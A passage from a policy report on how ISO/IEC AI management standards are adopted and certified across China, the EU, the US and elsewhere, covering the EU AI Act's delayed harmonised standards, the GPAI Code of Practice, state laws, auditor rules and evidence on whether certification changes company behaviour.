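- CEN published the text as a European standard, which its members must then take over.
- A standard that JTC 21 wrote for the AI Act refers to it.
- The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, giving it legal effect.

The first fits the number best, because "more than 30" is much closer to CEN's 34 members than to the EU's 27 member states. The second is possible, because data quality is among the subjects in the Commission's request. The third is almost certainly wrong, because by 21 October 2026 the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

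The Chinese reports name no European body or document, and no known European announcement confirms them. Europe most likely adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 as a voluntary standard, as it did ISO/IEC 42001. If so, the claim is partly true, but "compliance assessment" suggests a legal role that the standard does not have. Yicai also credits a Chinese data committee with making the standard, although SC 42's members approved it.

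Even the modest version would have some value as evidence, because it would mean that European bodies were willing to publish a Chinese-edited text unchanged for their own companies. But the text covers how an organisation manages the quality of its data, which is a process norm with little connection to severe risks.

#### The delay of 2026

The standards were late, and the EU changed the law partly for that reason.

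| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission moves the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also miss |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC decide to shorten their procedure |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286; the amended AI Act enters into force |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |
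| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Council gave final approval to the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in late June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. Those systems include AI for employment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

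CEN and CENELEC had tried to catch up by dropping the formal vote that normally follows a draft's enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry under the shortened procedure goes straight to publication, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next edition. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saved time, but a national body that found a fault during the enquiry had to either accept publication with the fault or vote against the whole draft.

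The first harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, which covers quality management systems, took three years from request to publication. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 was still developing the other standards.

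In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules on access. Those rules matter more when a standard determines how companies can satisfy a law on fundamental rights than when it is a voluntary text.

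### The code of practice for the largest models

None of these standards deals specifically with the most capable models. The AI Act regulates them separately as general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category based on a model's size and capability rather than its use. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them. It instead pointed developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

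The code is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign it. A developer can use the code to show compliance, and one that declines to sign must show compliance another way. The code does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

The code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
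- loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct or shut down a model
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour

A developer that signs must write a Safety and Security Framework before placing its model on the market. The framework defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the developer's current models can do. The developer also estimates when it might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. It runs lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a given amount of training computation or number of users. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity and is two days if a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

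The code would constrain the developer of the pathogen model much more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The developer could not leave biological weapons off its list or exclude the new model from the scope of its system. It would have to test the model and define in advance what level of help counts as a higher tier. Developers A and B could still choose different levels, because the code lets each developer set its own tiers.

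Part of the code resembles a management standard. One of its commitments covers who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to apply it. Developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ziosi and colleagues had found these to be strengths of ISO's risk standards and weak points in most developers' frameworks. The code shows that one text can contain both process rules and named severe risks, though SC 42 has not published one that does.

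The code is also not a shared norm in the sense that an SC 42 standard is, because China and the United States had no vote on it. The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones, so the code may still change their practice. But the two governments can treat it as foreign regulation, and developers that stay out of the European market can ignore it.

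### The United States: adoption without a federal law

The American edition of ISO/IEC 42001, adopted in 2024, is identical to the international standard, and ANSI's web store sells it under the INCITS name. No federal law requires companies to follow it. The closest thing to a general requirement is the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own where this is practical and lawful. An agency that buys AI systems could therefore cite ISO/IEC 42001 in a contract, but the act does not require it to.

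NIST uses the international texts mostly as a source of definitions. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework adapts its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989 and its definition of risk from ISO 31000. NIST has also published a comparison of the framework with a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. These links let a company use one set of records for both the framework and the ISO standard, and they show that American and international thinking about process is similar. They create no obligation, because the NIST framework is voluntary.

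State law goes further. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which concerns discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, named ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as benchmarks for judging a company's risk management. A company that found and corrected a breach could also cite compliance with one of them in its defence. This is the most direct legal use of ISO/IEC 42001 in the United States, but it is uncertain, because in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow further debate about its content. Texas passed a law in 2025 with a similar defence, which names NIST's profile for generative AI and accepts other recognised national or international frameworks, which should include ISO/IEC 42001.

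California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, matters more for severe risks. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of cyberattacks, and of models evading their developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

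California's law also requires a developer to describe how it builds national and international standards into its framework. Under existing standards, a developer can satisfy this clause by describing its management system. If SC 42 published a standard on testing for dangerous biological capabilities, every large developer under the law would have to explain how it had responded to that standard. An American standard such as INCITS 594202x could have the same effect sooner.

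A federal law could remove these duties. A December 2025 executive order sought to limit state regulation of AI, but Zhang and colleagues write that state laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them. In the United States, any shared norm therefore depends on two states' laws and developers' own policies.

### Agreement outside the committee

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the EU's code and California's law all name weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as hazards. Zhang and colleagues see this as an emerging convergence around frontier safety policies. The evidence for convergence is strong for the hazards but weaker for the policies, which the EU code and the two American states call for but Chinese regulators do not. Zhang and colleagues argue that China should adopt such policies, so they have some reason to stress the similarities.

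None of the three documents came from SC 42. Rival governments separately reached similar lists of dangers, probably because they read the same research and watched the same companies. This weakens the claim that governments need a joint committee to agree on what the dangers are. It also means that naming those dangers in an ISO/IEC text would not require any of the three to accept something new. Common thresholds would be new, since none of the three documents sets one.

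### Adoption elsewhere

Smaller economies have generally adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Standards Australia (2024) announced its edition in February 2024, two months after ISO and IEC published the original. Singapore Standards (2024) marks its edition, *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024*, as identical to the original. India's edition also reproduces the text unchanged. Adopting the standard is cheaper than writing a new one, and exporters can use one management system everywhere.

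Singapore then took a different course from China and the EU. It wanted a common way to test generative AI, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, and proposed the work to SC 42 instead of keeping it as a national text. A small country gains little from a test that only its own companies use, whereas China and the EU can write their own rules at home because their markets are large enough to make those rules influential.

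The table follows ISO/IEC 42001 through the jurisdictions above.

| Jurisdiction | National or regional edition | Technical changes | Role in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GB/T 45081-2024, November 2024 | Most likely none | Recommended; assessments of generative AI services use TC260's requirements |
| EU and other CEN members | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, March 2026 | None | No presumption of conformity with the AI Act; EN 18286 provides it for quality management |
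| United States | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) | None | Voluntary; Colorado's 2024 act named it as a yardstick |
| Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | None | Voluntary |
| India | Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, 2024 | None | Voluntary |
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, February 2024 | None | Voluntary |

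## Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and what it shows

A country can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 even if no company there follows it. Companies that want to show they follow the standard usually buy a certificate. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, points out that ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Certification bodies do both, and the organisation under audit normally chooses and pays them.

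If a developer in Beijing and a developer in San Francisco hold the same certificate, how strongly that suggests they follow the same safety rules depends on what the auditors checked, how competent they were, and whether certified companies behave differently from others.

### How an organisation gets a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, sets out the procedure.

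1. The organisation decides which activities the certificate will cover (its scope) and writes its statement of applicability, the list of controls it has chosen.
2. In the stage 1 audit, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready.
3. In the stage 2 audit, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether the system works as described.
4. Someone at the certification body who was not on the audit team decides whether to grant the certificate. The organisation must first fix any major breach, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan.
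5. Auditors return at least once every calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole system.
6. The certificate expires after three years unless the organisation passes a recertification audit.

The certificate of Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that makes software for hearing clinics, shows the sequence of certification. The company's statement of applicability dates from 12 March 2026. The auditors were last on site on 2 April, and the certification body made its decision on 9 April. The first surveillance audit is due within a year of the decision.

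If the developer of the pathogen model sought certification, the stage 2 auditors would read its report on the experiment in which the model raised untrained people's success on the stand-in tasks from 12% to 30%. They would also talk to the people who ran the experiment and look for a manager's approval of the remaining risk. They would not repeat the experiment or attack the model's safeguards themselves, because they are auditing the management system. Leading developers release new models several times a year, so a model could be released and retired between two audit visits.

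### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

In most countries any firm can audit a company and issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An accredited certificate comes from a certification body whose competence a national accreditation body has checked. Accreditation bodies also check one another under an international agreement, so that an accredited certificate from one country should count in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which used to run this agreement for management systems, has merged with its counterpart for laboratories to form Global ACI.

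China's accreditation body, CNAS, was among the first members of Global ACI in October 2025, and its recognition agreements cover 133 countries and economies, according to Legal Daily's *193万份有效认证证书全球领跑* (2026). An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in China therefore has a formal claim to recognition in the United States.

Accreditation for this standard is still new. BSI announced British accreditation in November 2025, in addition to its Dutch accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). American accreditation followed in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Six months later, only four certification bodies worldwide had accreditation for the standard from the joint system of Australia and New Zealand, according to Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026).

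BSI, the British national body, votes on SC 42's texts and also sells audits against one of them, ISO/IEC 42001. ANSI, which casts the American vote, owns the board that accredits American certifiers. Both organisations therefore have a commercial reason to prefer standards that companies can be certified against to guidance. No public record shows whether this has influenced SC 42's choice of projects.

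No independent body has checked the auditor behind an unaccredited certificate, though the audit itself may have been good. Certificates can also be forged. The operators of CertSearch, the IAF's public database of accredited certificates, detected an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year, according to IAF (2024).

In China a certification body needs a government licence and can then also seek accreditation from CNAS. At the end of 2025, CNAS had accredited 340 of the country's 1,214 certification bodies, according to GMT8 Press' *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026). About 1.93 million valid certificates carried the CNAS mark at the end of August 2026, Legal Daily reported. That was fewer than half of all valid certificates, which the regulator put at more than 4.32 million the following month, according to Yicai.

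These totals cover every kind of certificate, including those for products, and some unmarked certificates may have foreign accreditation. Even so, a buyer cannot assume that a Chinese certificate is accredited. The regulator is also making licences harder to get. Rules it published in September 2026 require certification bodies to appoint a quality director and employ a minimum number of auditors.

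### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

SC 42 wrote a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds AI-specific rules to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

| Subject | Rule in ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|
| Independence | The certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do their internal audits |
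| Auditors' background | University-level education or training, four years' work in IT or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI |
| Auditors' training | At least 24 hours, plus ten days of auditing or three full audits in the past five years |
| Team leaders | Three supervised audits; until the end of 2027, ISO/IEC 27001 audits can stand in for AI ones |
| Outsourcing | Not allowed |
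| The certificate | Must identify the version of the statement of applicability, and state that it gives no right to label products |

Under the independence rule, an auditor may point out that a developer's tests of its safeguards are weak, but may not recommend a particular way to improve them. A certifier also cannot avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection".

The rules on competence are less demanding for a frontier developer. The audit team as a whole must understand the AI techniques and uses within the scope, the client's line of business and the laws on AI. It must also be able to trace incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. The rules don't mention biology, cyberattacks or tests for dangerous capabilities, so a team could meet them all without having anyone able to judge whether a rise from 12% to 30% is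 alarming. The auditors could check that the developer had asked qualified biologists, but they would have to rely on the biologists' answer.

Secrecy would also complicate an audit, because a developer has good reason to withhold its biology tests, which could guide an attacker. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the client to declare before the audit which records it cannot show, and the certification body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. This gives the certification body leverage over a secretive client, but a body that wants the contract has an incentive to decide that it can manage without the records.

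Because the rules are international, accreditation bodies in different countries can all apply them. India's accreditation board, NABCB, has already reprinted them clause by clause in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Audits of the same organisation should therefore become more alike across countries, at least in procedure. American AI companies received their first certificates in late 2024 and early 2025, before the rules were final.

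### How many certificates there are

No count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is yet reliable enough to compare countries. The usual source is the ISO Survey, an annual count of valid certificates from accredited bodies. The edition with figures for the end of 2025, published in October 2026, is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). But its headline figures are for the three largest standards, on quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and workplace safety (ISO 45001).

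Those figures set an upper limit on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The survey found more than 3.28 million certificates in all, and the three largest standards account for about 2.95 million, leaving some 330,000 for every other standard. In 2024 the others had about 271,000, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*. If none of them lost certificates, at most about 70,000 are left for the two standards new to the survey, ISO/IEC 42001 and a standard on legal compliance. The true number for ISO/IEC 42001 is probably far smaller, because information security certificates, the largest share of the others, have been growing quickly.

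Figures by country need even more care, because China holds so many certificates that a gap in its reporting can distort the world total. In 2024 China had 651,851 of the 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates, or 44%, while the United States had 28,783. China's accreditation body did not take part in the survey for 2023, according to *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025) by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt.

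| Year | ISO 9001 certificates | ISO 14001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,266,000 | 529,853 |
| 2023, without China's accreditation body | 837,978 | 300,410 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 |
| 2025 | 1,611,729 | 739,390 |

Because China's certificates are missing from the 2023 data, the worldwide number of ISO 9001 certificates appears to fall by a third that year and then grow by 76% in 2024. Excluding China, the 2024 total was about 822,000, slightly fewer than in 2023. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, writes that the reason for China's absence is unknown and asks how far anyone can trust the survey.

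The survey's totals also depend on which certification bodies report, because those bodies supply the numbers (ISO, 2021). Since October 2024 the IAF has required certifiers to upload their certificates to CertSearch, which should help. But according to DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, Germany's accreditation body does not enforce this rule and warns that uploading may even be unlawful. An American or Chinese lead in ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could therefore partly reflect who reports. A large number would not prove good management of AI either, because companies often seek certificates when buyers demand them.

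### Certified developers and what their certificates cover

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

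The certificate's scope matters more than the clean result. Textract reads text in scanned documents and Transcribe turns speech into text, so neither could plausibly help anyone make a pathogen. Bedrock matters more for severe risks because it gives customers access to powerful models, including some from other developers. AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock, but not how a developer such as Anthropic trained a model offered there or decided to release it.

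Anthropic received its certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026). The handbook calls it the first, but AWS had announced its certification earlier. Anthropic may have been the first certified company devoted mainly to developing frontier models. The handbook also lists IBM's Granite, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. Granite is a family of AI models, so a certificate can be tied to models as well as to cloud products. Since the list also includes an airport, the name of the standard reveals little about what a certificate holder does.

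In China, Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk obtained a certificate in 2025. In June 2026 the China Quality Certification Centre certified Wukong, DingTalk's platform for AI agents that carry out office tasks. According to DingTalk, the assessment covered ethics and fairness, training data quality, human oversight and transparency, and the platform has protections against malicious prompts and contaminated models. Both certificates are for DingTalk products, while Alibaba's best-known models, the Qwen family, come from a different part of the company.

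Foreign auditors also work for Chinese companies. SGS, a Swiss testing and certification firm, certified the phone maker vivo in September 2026, according to PR Newswire's *vivo获颁SGS ISO/IEC 42001认证 智能终端行业AI治理迈入体系化新阶段* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, BSI certified the national standards body, which uses AI to check data in its laboratories.

Any such list is incomplete, since companies need not announce a certificate or publish its scope. If a leading developer has not announced one, that is therefore only weak evidence that it has none. A company's name on a certificate also does not show whether the auditors looked at the training of its strongest model. Auditdata's certificate, for example, covers the use of AI to support its software development, consulting and internal work. The same standard would apply to a laboratory's training of a frontier model if the laboratory included that training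 in the certificate's scope.

### Whether certified companies behave better

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence of its effects. The earliest certificates are only now reaching the end of their first three-year cycle, and no known study compares certified AI developers with similar uncertified ones. The closest evidence comes from older management standards.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones can mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates. Suppose certified factories have four injuries a year per hundred workers and uncertified ones have six. If the certified factories already had four before their audits, certification did not lower their injury rate. A useful study has to compare companies that looked similar before certification and follow both groups over time.

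In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so it is not very surprising that the gains were mostly commercial.

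A standard directly about safety did better. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used US government injury records to study OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is the best reason to think that a management standard can change behaviour as well as paperwork, even though each company sets its own targets.

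The result may not carry over to severe AI risks. Workplace injuries are common enough for managers to learn from them and researchers to count them, but disasters such as an epidemic that a chatbot helped to cause would be too rare for either. Researchers could instead compare how quickly certified and uncertified developers fix reported weaknesses, or how often they release models before finishing their safety tests. Any such study would be small, because there are only a few dozen leading developers.

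Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor, in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), surveyed Chinese companies certified to the ISO 9000 quality standards. Even with certification, the companies followed the standard more closely in their daily work when customers cared about it, checked on them and seemed likely to punish lapses. This suggests that an AI developer whose customers only want to see a certificate could meet ISO/IEC 42001 mainly on paper. That is a particular danger when the people at risk are members of the public rather than customers.

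A newer study, *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade* by Wu, Liu and Niu, covers the information security standard, which is closer to ISO/IEC 42001. They compared countries and then Chinese provinces over time, using the number of certificates as their measure, and also studied two Chinese technology companies, H3C and DPtech. More certificates were associated with more digital trade, especially in developing countries. Within China, the association was stronger in richer provinces and weak in the central region.

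Wu and colleagues describe the certificate as a passport to markets such as government, finance and telecommunications, where tenders often require it or award points for it. That is good evidence about why companies get certified. It is much weaker evidence about security, for several reasons:

- The outcome is trade, so a company with a certificate and poor security would still count as a success if it won more contracts.
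- Companies that plan to export may seek certificates first, in which case the trade plans cause the certificates.
- The claim that the standard makes security incidents less likely comes from the two company cases, with no uncertified companies for comparison.
- ISO, which publishes the standard, funded the research, and three master's students carried it out under their professors' guidance.

The study also shows how the gap in China's reporting can affect research. It counts 82,566 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for 2023, while GlobalSTD counts 47,291. The difference of about 35,000 is close to China's total for 2024, so one count probably includes Chinese certificates that the other lacks. Researchers who use these counts to measure the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 will need to check for the same problem.

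Certification can accompany better behaviour, most clearly when the standard covers a harm that the company can measure and outsiders care about the result. The severe risks of frontier models do not reliably meet either condition, because the harms are rare and so hard to measure, and buyers of office software have little reason to ask about pathogen risks.

### A certificate in Beijing and one in San Francisco

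If two developers, one in each city, both hold accredited certificates that cover the training of their strongest models, they have met the same clauses, since China's edition of the standard appears to be an unchanged translation. Both have assessed their risks, named the people responsible and shown their records to outside auditors, who return every year. If a government or customer asked either company who had approved a release and on what evidence, the company should have an answer on file. This gives two rival political systems a common practice, which would be a useful basis for inspections if their governments ever agreed on them.

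The limits in those files may be quite different because each developer sets its own, and both developers would keep their certificates as long as they followed their own rules.

Audits can also differ because local laws differ. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42006 must know the legal duties that apply to AI, and a company's management system must take account of them. In Beijing these are the content rules and security assessment for public chatbots, while in San Francisco they include California's duty to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. Two equally strict auditors could therefore focus on different dangers. For example, the San Francisco auditor might examine weapons risks because of state law when the Beijing auditor did not.

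Most real pairs of certificates will have even less in common than this one, because their scopes will differ. A customer, insurer or regulator comparing two developers needs the scope and the statement of applicability from each. The certificate must identify the version of the statement that the auditors used. Anyone who also wants to know how much danger either company accepts would have to ask for its risk criteria, which need not appear in either document.
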